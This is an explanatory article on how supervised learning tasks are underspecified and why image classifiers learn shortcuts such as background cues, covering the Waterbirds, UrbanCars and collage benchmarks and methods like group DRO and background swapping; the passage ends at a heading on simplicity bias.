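# How machine-learning tasks are underspecified, and why models learn shortcuts

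## How labels, a dataset and a loss define a task

In supervised learning, a program learns to answer a question from examples that people have already answered. It is the usual choice when nobody can write down a rule for finding the answer. No one has a workable formula for which patterns of pixels show a duck, for example, so the designer of a bird classifier supplies a way of scoring guesses and photographs labeled with the right answers. A training procedure then adjusts the program until its guesses score well. Programs that read chest X-rays or filter spam are built the same way.

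The designer usually also has in mind how the program should reach the answer. Someone who wants a program to sort landbirds from waterbirds expects it to use the bird's bill, feet and plumage. This is the intended rule, but the photographs, labels and scoring don't specify it. People mostly photograph waterbirds with water behind them, so a program that looks only at the background will be right nearly every time, but it will get a duck on a lawn wrong. A rule that scores well on data like the training data but fails when conditions change is called a shortcut. The bird's body is the core feature, the part of the input that the designer wants the program to use. The water is a spurious feature, which merely accompanies the label in the data.

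*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) treats "spurious" and "shortcut" features as largely synonymous, though it associates "spurious" more with accidents of a badly built dataset and "shortcut" more with features that a model learns easily. In May 2026, *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* noted that researchers still had no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature.

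### What the designer supplies

The task specification is everything the designer gives the learning process to show what she wants: the label set, the examples, the loss and the test.

The label set is the list of permitted answers, here "landbird" and "waterbird". The examples are pairs, each a photograph x (to the computer, a long list of pixel values) and its label y. The model is a function with adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters, of which a neural network may have many millions. For each photograph the model produces one score per label, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

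p(label k) = exp(score k) / sum over all labels j of exp(score j)

The loss measures how bad those probabilities are. The most common one for classification is cross-entropy, and for a single photograph it comes down to

loss = −log p(correct label)

with the natural logarithm. A model that gives the correct label probability 1 pays nothing. Grosse, in *Lecture 1, Part 3*, a set of teaching notes on classifiers, works out the other end of the scale: a probability of 0.01 for the correct label costs 4.6, and a probability of 0.00001 costs 11.5. Confident mistakes are expensive.

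Training then minimises the average of this loss over all N examples:

average loss = (1/N) × sum over i of −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

The usual method is gradient descent. The computer works out which small change to each parameter would lower the average loss, makes all those changes at once, and repeats the process many thousands of times.

The last step is to test the model on a random portion of the photographs, which the designer set aside before training, and count how many it gets right. Because the split is random, these held-out photographs come from the same source as the training ones. They are in-distribution, or "i.i.d." (independent and identically distributed). Photographs from a different source, such as another continent or another kind of camera, are out-of-distribution. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine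 Learning*, describe a good held-out score as a contract about the model's aggregate performance on future data from the training source. The contract does not cover how the model gets its answers or how it performs on data from other sources.

### Three substitutions

In machine learning, a proxy is a measurable objective that stands in for what the designer wants. An ordinary classifier has three layers of proxies, and some cause much more trouble than others.

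One replacement puts the loss in place of accuracy. The designer wants few mistakes, but gradient descent can't minimise the number of mistakes directly. As Grosse explains, a tiny change to a parameter almost never flips an answer, so the gradient of the error count is zero nearly everywhere. Cross-entropy is a surrogate, a smoother quantity that falls as the answers improve. Of the three replacements, only this one has real mathematical support. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*, prove that, when the family of models is rich enough to contain the best possible predictor, the excess error rate is at most the square root of twice the excess cross-entropy ("excess" meaning the distance above the best achievable value). If a model's expected cross-entropy is within 0.005 of the optimum, its error rate is within √0.01, or ten percentage points, of the optimum. This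 guarantee is loose, and it holds only for the distribution on which the loss is measured.

Another substitution is the dataset for the world, since the loss is averaged over whichever photographs somebody happened to collect. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard example: cows in photographs mostly stand on grass, and networks trained on such photographs fail to recognize a cow on a beach. The paper adds that collecting far more data of the same sort does not remove these shortcut opportunities, because the regularity often reflects where cows really stand.

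The label stands in for the designer's intention, but it records the answer and not the reason for it. "Waterbird" is the correct label for a duck on a pond whether the choice was based on the duck or the pond. Geirhos and colleagues make the same point about whole datasets. Researchers built ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to measure object recognition, but networks seem to do well on it mostly by picking up patches of texture. In the same paper, Geirhos and colleagues recount an example from animal psychology, in which rats in a maze appeared to have remarkable colour vision until the experimenters worked out that the animals were smelling the paint. This anecdote comes from a personal communication, so it is more an illustration than evidence.

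A designer can, at least in principle, repair a dataset by photographing ducks on lawns. It is much less clear what they could add to a label to show why it applies.

### A tie between two rules

Suppose the training set has 1,000 photographs, 500 of landbirds on land and 500 of waterbirds on water. One rule, the bird rule, gives probability 0.99 to the class that the bird's body indicates. Another, the background rule, gives probability 0.99 to "landbird" when the background is land and to "waterbird" when it is water.

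Both rules classify all 1,000 photographs correctly, giving the correct label a probability of 0.99 each time. The loss on each photograph is therefore −log 0.99 = 0.01005 under either rule, and so is the average loss. Training compares rules only by their average loss, which is the same for both.

The held-out test can't distinguish the two rules either. If the designer sets aside another 200 photographs from the same source, each again has a matching background, so both rules get the same score. The same would be true of a million more. Training for longer doesn't help either. A model can lower its loss by becoming more confident, and raising the probability it gives the correct label from 0.99 to 0.999 cuts the loss per photograph to about 0.001, but a model that has learned backgrounds can do this equally well.

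If we add one photograph of a duck on a lawn, the bird rule's loss on it is 0.01005, the same as on the others. The background rule gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.01, so its loss is 4.605. The average loss over all 1,001 photographs is 0.01005 for the bird rule and 0.01464 for the background rule, so one exception in a thousand is enough to give the intended rule a lower loss.

### Stars and moons

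In a small experiment of this kind, Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple three-layer, fully connected network, in which every pixel feeds into every unit of the first layer, to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the researchers put the shapes in other positions, it did no better than random guessing. It had learned to sort the pictures by position, whereas a person would normally sort them by shape.

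They use this example to sort decision rules into four nested classes. The widest class contains every possible rule, including useless ones such as answering "star" whenever the picture has a white pixel (both shapes are white). The second contains the rules that get the training pictures right. Some of these overfit: a lookup table that stores each training picture with its answer would be perfect on those pictures and fail on new ones. The third contains the rules that also pass the held-out test from the same source. In the toy problem, at least three different rules do this: going by shape, going by position, and counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. The innermost class contains the intended solution, which also works on out-of-distribution pictures. Randomising the sizes eliminates the pixel-counting rule, and randomising the positions eliminates the position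 rule.

The held-out test is good at detecting lookup tables, which is its purpose, but it doesn't detect the position rule. The scheme also relies on human judgement about which solution counts as intended. Geirhos and colleagues concede that this is "in the eye of the beholder", and researchers disagree about it for real tasks, though not for the stars and moons.

According to a footnote in the paper, a convolutional network, which scans the whole picture with the same small filters, could not have learned the position shortcut because its design makes position hard to use. A different architecture would therefore have produced a different rule from the same pictures, labels and loss.

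### Inductive bias, and why data cannot replace it

Whatever makes a learning method prefer one rule over another that fits the data equally well is its inductive bias. Every method has one. The argument for this is a matter of counting, and the bird photographs are enough to show it. There are four kinds of photograph, and the training set contains two of them. Four rules agree with everything in it:

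| Photograph | Follow the bird | Follow the background | "Waterbird" if either is watery | "Waterbird" only if both are |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landbird on land (500 in the data) | landbird | landbird | landbird | landbird |
| Waterbird on water (500 in the data) | waterbird | waterbird | waterbird | waterbird |
| Waterbird on land (none) | waterbird | landbird | waterbird | landbird |
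| Landbird on water (none) | landbird | waterbird | waterbird | landbird |

For the duck on the lawn, two of the four rules answer "waterbird" and two answer "landbird". The data are exactly neutral.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) give the general result in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. With n possible inputs, k possible labels and m inputs already seen, exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ complete labellings agree with the data, and for any unseen input they divide equally among the k possible labels. (In the table, n is 4 and both k and m are 2.) Their example is a function that takes and returns whole numbers from 0 to 18, and sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Nearly everyone guesses that it sends 0 to 0, because they assume it returns its input. But x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), with the arithmetic wrapping round at 19, fits the three observations just as well and sends 0 to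 9. In all, 19¹⁶ functions fit, about 288 quintillion, and the preference for the simple one comes from the person guessing.

More data leaves fewer surviving rules. Adding a few photographs of ducks on lawns, for example, would leave only the rules in the table that label them correctly. But photographs vary in far more than two respects. If they varied in just thirty yes-or-no ways, there would be over a billion kinds of photograph, and any smaller collection would leave some kinds unseen. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that learning a bias from experience, by trying many problems and keeping the preferences that worked, is itself a learning problem. The past problems are the examples and the next problem is the unseen input, so the same counting argument applies.

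Results like this are called no-free-lunch theorems. David Wolpert, who proved the best-known ones in the 1990s, took them to mean that all learning algorithms are equivalent. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, dispute this. They argue that Wolpert's conclusion requires every possible labelling of the world to be equally likely, which amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because the past then never carries information about the future. They draw a more modest lesson, that any procedure that reaches conclusions from data alone must contain a bias. They also point out that many standard methods take this bias as an explicit second input, the class of models that the user chooses to consider. This reading seems right for the bird example. The designer doesn't have to treat the four columns of the table as equally plausible, because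 she knows that a waterbird is defined by its body. The task is underspecified because its specification doesn't include that knowledge.

Experiments are needed to find out what a neural network's bias favours. Geirhos and colleagues trace the bias to the architecture, the training data, the loss and the optimiser (the particular variant of gradient descent), and say that the interactions among these are poorly understood. The loss is perhaps the least obvious of the four, but Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) demonstrated its effect in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. They trained a very simple model, a weighted sum of 300 numbers, on 1,000 examples with the labels +1 and −1. One of the numbers was the label itself. Another was a shortcut that matched the label in 90% of cases, multiplied by 10. The other 298 were random noise. A model that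 put all its weight on the first number would never make a mistake. The trained model got every training example right but scored below 40%, worse than chance, on test data in which the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time.

The model's training loss had fallen to about a billionth, so it had not got stuck. It relied on the shortcut because gradient descent on cross-entropy, when perfect separation is possible, drifts towards the smallest set of weights that gives every example a margin of at least 1. An example's margin is its label times the model's score, so it is positive when the answer is right. Because the shortcut is multiplied by 10, a weight of 0.1 on it has the same effect as a weight of 1 on the true feature. The model still has to fit the roughly 100 examples where the shortcut is wrong, but it can do that by memorising their values in the 298 noise columns. Even with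 the weights this requires, the total is smaller than if the model relied on the true feature. In the bird example, this is like classifying by background and memorising the few ducks on lawns.

Puli and colleagues then changed only the loss. Their version falls as the margin grows to a threshold and rises beyond it, which pulls all the margins towards the same value. For the linear problem, they prove that if there are more examples than numbers in each input, a model with equal margins on every example uses only the true feature. Losses of this kind also reduced reliance on shortcuts in experiments on several image and language tasks, which the proof does not cover.

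### Underspecification and structural conflict

Models can learn shortcuts for different reasons, and most later work relies on a distinction drawn by D'Amour and colleagues. They call a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many different predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. Similarly, knowing that two numbers add up to 10 isn't enough to tell you what they are. The tie over the 1,000 photographs and the stars and moons are both examples of underspecification. The intended rule is among those that score best, but other rules score just as well, so something other than the score determines which one the model learns. This can be as arbitrary as the random initial values of the parameters. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiments, training runs that differed only in those values produced models that behaved differently once the data changed.

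In the other state, structural conflict, a rule that uses the spurious feature scores better on the training source than the intended rule does. One example is a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. A doctor may have made the mark because of something the photograph does not show. If so, the ink adds information, and the best possible predictor on that dataset has to use it, even though the marks will be missing when the network is needed to help with the diagnosis.

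The bird photographs turn into a structural conflict with one change. Suppose that in 100 of the 1,000 the bird is a distant speck, so that its body says nothing and the bird rule can only answer 0.5. Each of those photographs costs it 0.693, and its average loss rises to 0.078. The background rule stays at 0.010. Training that works exactly as it should will now prefer the background. (Whether the designer ought to mind is another matter. A birdwatcher would also use the lake to guess at a speck.)

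When a pipeline is underspecified, a model can follow the intended rule without losing held-out accuracy, so adding a constraint that selects that rule need not lower the score. In a structural conflict, the designer has to accept a lower score on her own test set or change the data. D'Amour and colleagues suggest telling the two apart by comparing identically trained models, which should share the same defect under a structural conflict but can differ under underspecification. If repeated runs disagree outside the training source, the pipeline is underspecified. Agreement is inconclusive, because it may come from a conflict or from a strong inductive bias that leads every run to the same choice among rules that fit equally well.

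In the linear model with 300 inputs, the true feature predicts held-out labels better than the shortcut does, but training failed to find the better rule. The model was right on about 90% of fresh examples where the shortcut matched the label and on about 30% of the others, so on new data from its training source it would have scored roughly 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30%, or 84%. The true feature alone gives 100%, so an ordinary held-out test would have shown that something was wrong. Waterbirds, the benchmark used in much of this debate, is closer to this case than to an exact tie, because a small share of its training birds appear against the wrong background.

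## Waterbirds: sorting birds by the background behind them

Waterbirds is a dataset for measuring how much an image classifier relies on the background. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs in CUB-200-2011, a dataset of bird species that includes a mask of each bird's outline, and pasted them onto scenes from another dataset. They labelled seabirds (such as albatrosses, gulls and puffins) and waterfowl (such as mallards and grebes) "waterbird", and all the others "landbird". The water scenes show oceans and natural lakes, and the land scenes show bamboo and broadleaf forests.

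In the training set they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Two labels and two backgrounds make four groups:

| Group | Training images | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |

In the test set, half of each kind of bird appears on each background, because a test set with the training proportions would contain too few mismatched birds to score them reliably. Sagawa and colleagues report the accuracy in the worst of the four groups, and also an average in which each group counts according to its share of the training set. This average estimates what an ordinary held-out test would have shown. A program that looked only at the background would average 95% and score 0% in the worst group. (One that always answered "landbird"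 would average 77%, also with 0% in the worst group.)

The researchers started with a ResNet-50, a convolutional network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and trained it further on Waterbirds by minimising the average cross-entropy. After 300 passes through the training set, the network classified every training image correctly. Its average accuracy on the test images was 97.3%, but its accuracy in the worst group was 60.0%. When the researchers stopped after a single pass, the average and worst-group test accuracies were 93.8% and 6.7%, close to those of the background-only program. The network therefore seems to have learned to use the background first. The later passes raised its accuracy on the mismatched training birds to 100%, but much of that improvement did not carry over to new birds, which suggests that the network had memorised many of the mismatched training birds.

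### Why the background lowers the loss

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the two kinds of bird are equally common and that every rule is calibrated, so that a rule that is right 95% of the time gives its answer a probability of 0.95. The background rule is right 95% of the time. Some birds are small or half hidden, so suppose that a rule based on the bird's body is right 90% of the time. The average losses are

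background rule: −0.95 × log 0.95 − 0.05 × log 0.05 = 0.199

bird rule: −0.90 × log 0.90 − 0.10 × log 0.10 = 0.325

The background rule has the lower loss, so this is a structural conflict, and more data from the same source would only confirm it.

The best predictor uses both the background and the bird. If the two cues make mistakes independently, their odds multiply. The background gives odds of 19 to 1 and the bird gives odds of 9 to 1, so when they agree the odds are 171 to 1, a probability of 0.994. When they disagree, the odds are 19 to 9 in favour of the background, a probability of 0.68. The combined rule has an average loss of 0.119, lower than either rule alone.

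| Rule | Average loss | Accuracy | Loss on mismatched birds | Accuracy on mismatched birds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Background only | 0.199 | 95% | 2.996 | 0% |
| Bird only | 0.325 | 90% | 0.325 | 90% |
| Both | 0.119 | 95% | 1.536 | 0% |

The combined rule uses the bird only to adjust its confidence, so it always gives the same answer as the background rule. A designer who tested whether the model used the bird would find that it did, but the model would still misclassify every duck on a lawn.

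The outcome depends on how accurately a model can judge the bird. If the bird rule were right 98% of the time, its loss would be 0.098, about half that of the background rule, and a combined rule would follow the bird rule whenever the two disagreed. Adding the background would still halve the loss, to 0.048. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) proves more generally that, for a simple linear model with independent cues, the best predictor weights every cue by its log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is how often the cue agrees with the label. The combined rule above is an instance of this result. Alavi discloses that AI tools drafted the proofs, but this one is easy to check by hand. The background stops being useful only when the model can always tell the label from the bird's body.

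### Minimising the worst group's loss

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, is a training method that changes the objective. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all the photographs. Group DRO works out the average loss in each group separately and minimises the largest of these:

group DRO objective = max over groups g of (1/n_g) × sum over i in g of −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

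n_g is the number of training photographs in group g. The expected loss on any mixture of the four groups is a weighted average of the four group losses, so it can't exceed the largest of them. A low worst-group loss therefore guarantees a low expected loss on every mixture, including one where half of all ducks stand on lawns. For the three rules in the table, the objective equals the loss on mismatched birds, which is 2.996 for the background rule, 1.536 for the combined rule and 0.325 for the bird rule. The bird rule has the lowest objective, although it had the highest average loss of the three.

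To minimise the objective, Sagawa and colleagues keep a weight for each group. After each batch of photographs, the algorithm raises the weights of the groups with high losses, then scales each photograph's effect on the parameters by its group's weight. This adds less than 5% to the running time. The method needs a group label for every training photograph, so somebody has to record the background as well as the bird. For Waterbirds this took no extra work, because the researchers chose the backgrounds themselves.

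Changing the objective was not enough, however. A network with millions of parameters can memorise all 4,795 photographs, including the 56 waterbirds on land. Once it has done so, the loss is close to zero in every group, and a model that is optimal for the average is also optimal for the worst group. With standard settings, group DRO reached 100% training accuracy in every group but only 76.9% test accuracy in the worst one. (Sagawa and colleagues describe this as no improvement over ordinary training. That is true of CelebA, their dataset of celebrity faces, where both methods scored 41.1%, but it is an odd description of a rise from 60.0% to 76.9% on Waterbirds.)

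They therefore added regularisation, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data. In one form, they penalised the squared size of the parameters 10,000 times more strongly than usual. In another, they stopped training after one pass through the data.

| Waterbirds test accuracy, 2019 | Ordinary, average | Ordinary, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
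| Standard settings | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| One pass | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| Best settings from a search | 97.0% | 63.7% | 93.5% | 91.4% |

A regularised network can't fit every photograph, so the objective determines which ones it gets wrong. Under the strong penalty, ordinary training did poorly on the rare birds, with worst-group accuracy falling to 35.7% even on the training set. Group DRO kept worst-group training accuracy at 97.5%, and most of that carried over to the test set because regularisation also narrows the gap between training and test accuracy. Regularisation alone doesn't solve the problem, since the penalty that improved group DRO made ordinary training much worse.

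The remaining gap was largest in the smallest group. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant they tuned. At the best value, C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to that of the 3,498 landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy under the strong penalty rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while the average fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

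After the search over settings, group DRO's average accuracy was 3.5 points lower than that of ordinary training. The calculation predicts this sort of loss when a model gives up a useful cue, although the different regularisation may account for some of it. If the birds were certain to keep their usual backgrounds, the ordinary network would be the better choice.

Much of the benefit came from showing the network the rare groups more often. Simply sampling all four groups equally often reached 88.0% accuracy in the worst group. But on a language task with six groups, the same resampling reached 64.8%, slightly worse than the 66.4% from ordinary training, while group DRO reached 77.7%. The choice of examples within the groups matters too. *Mind the Tail* (2026) studies how to pick a small training subset of Waterbirds. A random subset gave 52.3% worst-group accuracy. Changing the group proportions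 to match those of the paper's own selection method, which includes more mismatched birds, raised this to 63.7%. With those proportions, a subset of difficult examples gave 52.2%, and a subset of easy ones gave 64.0%.

### Training without the mismatched birds

Only 240 of the training birds, about 5%, are on the wrong background. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) removed all 240 and trained models with a range of methods on only the two majority groups.

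The full dataset contains a few birds on mismatched backgrounds. A model that classifies by background gets these birds wrong, so a designer can recover the intended rule by giving them more weight. If only the majority groups are included, the background always matches the label, as in the earlier example of 1,000 photographs, and there are no mismatched birds to reweight. Group labels don't help either, because all the waterbirds are in one group and all the landbirds in the other, so the group label repeats the class label.

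They also tested deep feature reweighting (DFR), which trains a network in the ordinary way and then retrains only its last layer on a set with equal numbers of images from every group. Another method they tested, introduced by Chang, Adam and Goldenberg in 2021, uses an exact mask of the bird in every training image to make altered images, some with a new background and some with the bird painted out.

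| Method | Information beyond the class labels | Worst group, trained on all four groups | Worst group, trained on majority groups only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | none | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO | group of every image | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| DFR | group-balanced set for the last layer | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Chang, Adam and Goldenberg | exact mask of every bird | 85.7% | 79.1% |
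| Background swapping | coarse masks of 287 birds | 93.0% | 92.2% |

Without the mismatched birds, both methods that depend on group labels did worse than ordinary training. Adding generic image alterations, such as blending pairs of images and shifting their colours, lowered ordinary training's score to 15.9%. The ordinary network used more than the background, since its overall accuracy on the balanced test set was 68.4%, and a program using only the background would get 50%. The bird photographs didn't teach it to prefer objects, so it presumably got some preference for them from its earlier training on ImageNet.

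### What 287 masks add

Roder and Schweighofer's own method, background swapping, did almost as well without the mismatched birds as with them. It works in three steps:

- **Finding the bird.** An annotator divides each of 287 photographs into a 16 × 16 grid and marks the squares that contain bird. A small network learns from these to mark the bird in all the other photographs.
- **Filling the hole.** The program cuts out each bird, and an image generator fills the gap with plausible scenery, which leaves a complete background without a bird.
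- **Recombining.** During training, the program pastes each bird onto a randomly chosen background after rotating, resizing or shifting it. Half the backgrounds come from photographs of waterbirds and half from photographs of landbirds, so the background no longer predicts the label.

The masks show where the bird is, but not whether it is a waterbird. Pasting the bird onto a new background adds the assumption that its label stays the same. Together, the masks and this assumption supply information missing from the labels, which is that the answer should depend on the bird's pixels and not on the background. The designer can express this by creating images that nobody photographed, such as ducks on lawns.

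This extra specification takes little work. One annotator marked the 287 images, 6% of the training set, in just over four hours, or about 50 seconds each. The masks can be rough as long as they cover the whole bird. Marking every square that touched the bird reduced accuracy very little, while marking only the squares that lay wholly inside it reduced accuracy a lot, probably because parts of the bird then stayed in the background. Filling the hole with the photograph's average colour instead of scenery lowered worst-group accuracy by only about two points.

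Roder and Schweighofer chose the settings behind the 92.2% with some knowledge of the mismatched birds, an advantage all the methods shared. They tuned every method by hand on the version with all four groups, partly using worst-group accuracy on the validation set (held-out images for choosing settings), and kept those settings when they removed the mismatched birds. They also point out that swapping backgrounds cannot remove a spurious feature on the object itself.

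The networks trained with background swapping classified about 95% of the balanced test birds correctly. This is a rough measure of how well such a network can judge a bird without help from the background, and it matches the accuracy of using the background alone in the training set. Judging by the bird and judging by the background therefore seem to work about equally well on Waterbirds, and a small change in the network or the training settings could make the network rely more on either one.

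### Scores in 2026, with and without group labels

The 2019 figures no longer reflect what these methods achieve. With the same ResNet-50 architecture, ordinary training now gets 74.9% accuracy on the worst group in Roder and Schweighofer's experiments and 74.1% in Alavi's, compared with about 60% in 2019. Group DRO has fallen from 91.4% to 82.2% and 86.3% in the same two studies. Differences in how researchers chose the final model probably explain much of this. Sagawa and colleagues searched over settings and kept the model with the best worst-group accuracy on a balanced validation set. Roder and Schweighofer used overall validation accuracy to decide when to stop training, and Alavi kept the model from the last training pass. Sagawa and colleagues warned that tuning would be harder in practice, where the validation set would usually be as skewed as the training set.

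Group labels in the validation set are thus a kind of specification too, and newer papers record which methods use them. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts methods into those that use group labels in training, those that use them only for validation, and those that use none. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) likewise lists whether each method needs group labels in the training set, the validation set, or both.

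With group labels, DFR is the strongest method in both sets of experiments, at 90.7% and 92.2%. Without them the range is much wider. ShortcutProbe, a 2025 method that uses only the class labels of the validation images, reached 85.6% in Alavi's tests. Alavi's own method, PEEL, edits a suspected cue in the training images, for example by replacing the background, and trains the network to give the same answer before and after. It reached 94.0% with the benchmark's own background-swapping operation. When an image generator had to make the edits, a version of the method got 80.0%. (A vision-language model that Roder and Schweighofer simply told to ignore the background got 70.6%.)

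The best scores no longer require group labels, but the designer must still specify something about the background in another way, such as with masks or an editing tool that can change the background without changing the bird.

### Several shortcuts at once

Researchers who test a method on Waterbirds already know what the shortcut is, because Sagawa and colleagues put it there. The birds have clean outlines, the backgrounds come in two kinds, and there is only one shortcut to find. A real dataset may contain several, and researchers aren't told what they are. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that the datasets available for studying spurious correlations are limited, and that several spurious features should be tested together.

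Li and colleagues introduced UrbanCars in 2023. The task is to tell urban cars from country cars. Each image combines a car, an urban or country background, and another object that belongs in one of those settings. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025) uses three versions, with the background, the object or both as the spurious feature. In the version with both, as *Inference Dynamics* (2026) explains, each cue agrees with the label 95% of the time, independently of the other, so both agree in 0.95² = 90.25% of the training images. For each label, *GRIT* (2025) reports 3,610 images where both cues agree with it, 190 where only the background disagrees, 190 where only the object disagrees, and 10 where both disagree.

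The same arithmetic as before shows why a second cue makes things harder. A calibrated rule that uses the background and the object together has an average loss of 0.083. A rule based on the car itself would have to be right more than 98% of the time to beat this, whereas beating the background alone takes just over 95%. Alavi's results fit this pattern:

| Worst-group accuracy (Alavi) | Group labels | Waterbirds | UrbanCars |
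| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | no | 74.1% | 20.0% |
| Just Train Twice | yes | 80.6% | 71.2% |
| Group DRO | yes | 86.3% | 80.5% |
| DFR | yes | 92.2% | 86.9% |
| ShortcutProbe | no | 85.6% | 88.5% |
| Edits with the benchmark's own operations | no | 93.5% | 94.1% |
| Edits by an image generator | no | 80.0% | 72.0% |

Just Train Twice trains one network, then trains a second with extra weight on the images the first got wrong. On UrbanCars, this removed the network's dependence on the background but increased its dependence on the object shown alongside the car. Li and colleagues named this the Whac-a-Mole effect. It can't be seen on a benchmark with only one such cue.

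Alavi's log-odds rule explains how it can happen. Suppose the car's body is right 90% of the time, for a log-odds of 2.2, and the background and the object are each right 95% of the time, for 2.9 each. When only the object is misleading, the total in favour of the correct label is 2.2 + 2.9 − 2.9 = 2.2, so the model gets the image right. If the model is trained to ignore the background, which had been cancelling out the object, the total falls to 2.2 − 2.9 = −0.7 and the model gets the same image wrong. When both cues mislead, ignoring the background improves the total from −3.7 to −0.7, but the model is still wrong. Alavi proves that in this setting, removing a cue never lowers worst-group accuracy, though it can lower accuracy on other groups.

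Alavi found the same pattern in a version of Waterbirds with a second cue, a faint watermark that matched the label 90% of the time. Training the network to ignore the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered accuracy on birds with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Training it to ignore both cues raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. Alavi also tested the assumption that an edit leaves the label correct. When 5% of the edited images kept their old label but showed the wrong kind of bird for it, and the network could still use the watermark as a shortcut, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%.

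The objection to Waterbirds is therefore partly right. Ordinary training does far worse with two shortcuts than with one, and repairs can have side effects that would not show up on Waterbirds. But once a method has the right editing operation for each cue, two shortcuts are no harder to remove than one. A version of Alavi's method can find shortcuts without a list of candidates. It compares captions of images that the network gets wrong or only narrowly right with captions of images that it classifies correctly and confidently, and on UrbanCars it identified both the background and the object. Making the edits was harder than finding the shortcuts. Across the composite datasets, only 14% to 43% of the generated edits that passed an automatic check changed the background to the other kind.

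UrbanCars images are still composites, with cues chosen by the dataset's makers, so they can't show how well these methods work on ordinary photographs. CelebA's images are closer to ordinary photographs. The task is to recognise blond hair, the spurious feature is gender, and the rare group is blond men. In 2019, group DRO with tuned settings raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 47.8% to 88.9%, so the method also works on images that aren't composites. It can also help when the groups aren't exactly right. In another experiment, Sagawa and colleagues withheld the gender labels and supplied a related one, "wearing lipstick", along with four distractors such as "eyeglasses". Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% using the gender labels and 37.8% for ordinary training under the same penalty.

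In these experiments, someone still had to suspect roughly the right feature. Alavi's automated search identified gender on CelebA, but in one run a later check removed the edit that changed gender, leaving only an edit for beards and an irrelevant one. In two other runs, no edits survived. The final worst-group accuracy was 42.8%, about the same as the 43.5% from identical retraining without any edits.

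## Collages: four equally predictive features and the one a network picks

In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) built a dataset of collages, each made of four tiles from standard datasets: a handwritten digit (MNIST), a house number photographed from the street (SVHN), a piece of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and a vehicle (CIFAR-10). There are two labels. In training images with the first label, the tiles show a handwritten 0, a house number 0, a pullover and an automobile. With the second label, they show a handwritten 1, a house number 1, a coat and a truck. Any one tile is enough to give the label. Waterbirds has a few birds on the wrong background, but no training collage has a mismatched tile. Someone looking at the collages also can't tell which tile is supposed to matter, whereas in Waterbirds it is clearly the bird.

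To find out which tile a network uses, the researchers made four test sets. In each, one tile still matches the label and the other three show either of their two classes at random. A network that uses only the handwritten digit will score close to 100% on the test set where the digit matches the label and about 50% on the others.

| Accuracy when only this tile is informative in the test | MNIST | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
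| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training, best of 32 networks | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| The same with dropout, best of 32 networks | 98.7% | 54.8% | 52.9% | 54.9% |
| Trained on collages where only this tile is informative | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

The 32 networks were small and fully connected, and differed only in their random starting values. All of them used the digit and ignored the other three tiles. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, made little difference. The bottom row shows that the same architecture can learn from each of the other tiles when the digit isn't predictive.

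### How equal the tiles are

All four tiles determine the label, but they are not equally useful to this network. A network that used only the vehicle would get about 69% on an ordinary held-out test, and one that used only the digit would get 99.7%. For this architecture, choosing a rule by its held-out score would therefore favor the digit.

A stronger network narrows the gap in accuracy between the four tiles. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) repeated the experiment on features from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. When only one tile was informative in training, accuracy was 100.0% for the digit, 98.0% for the house number, 92.3% for the clothing and 89.9% for the vehicle. When all four were informative, ordinary training still gave 99.8% on the digit test and between 49.9% and 50.7% on the others. The network made no use of the house number, even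 though a rule based on the house number could have been nearly as accurate as one based on the digit.

### Simplicity bias

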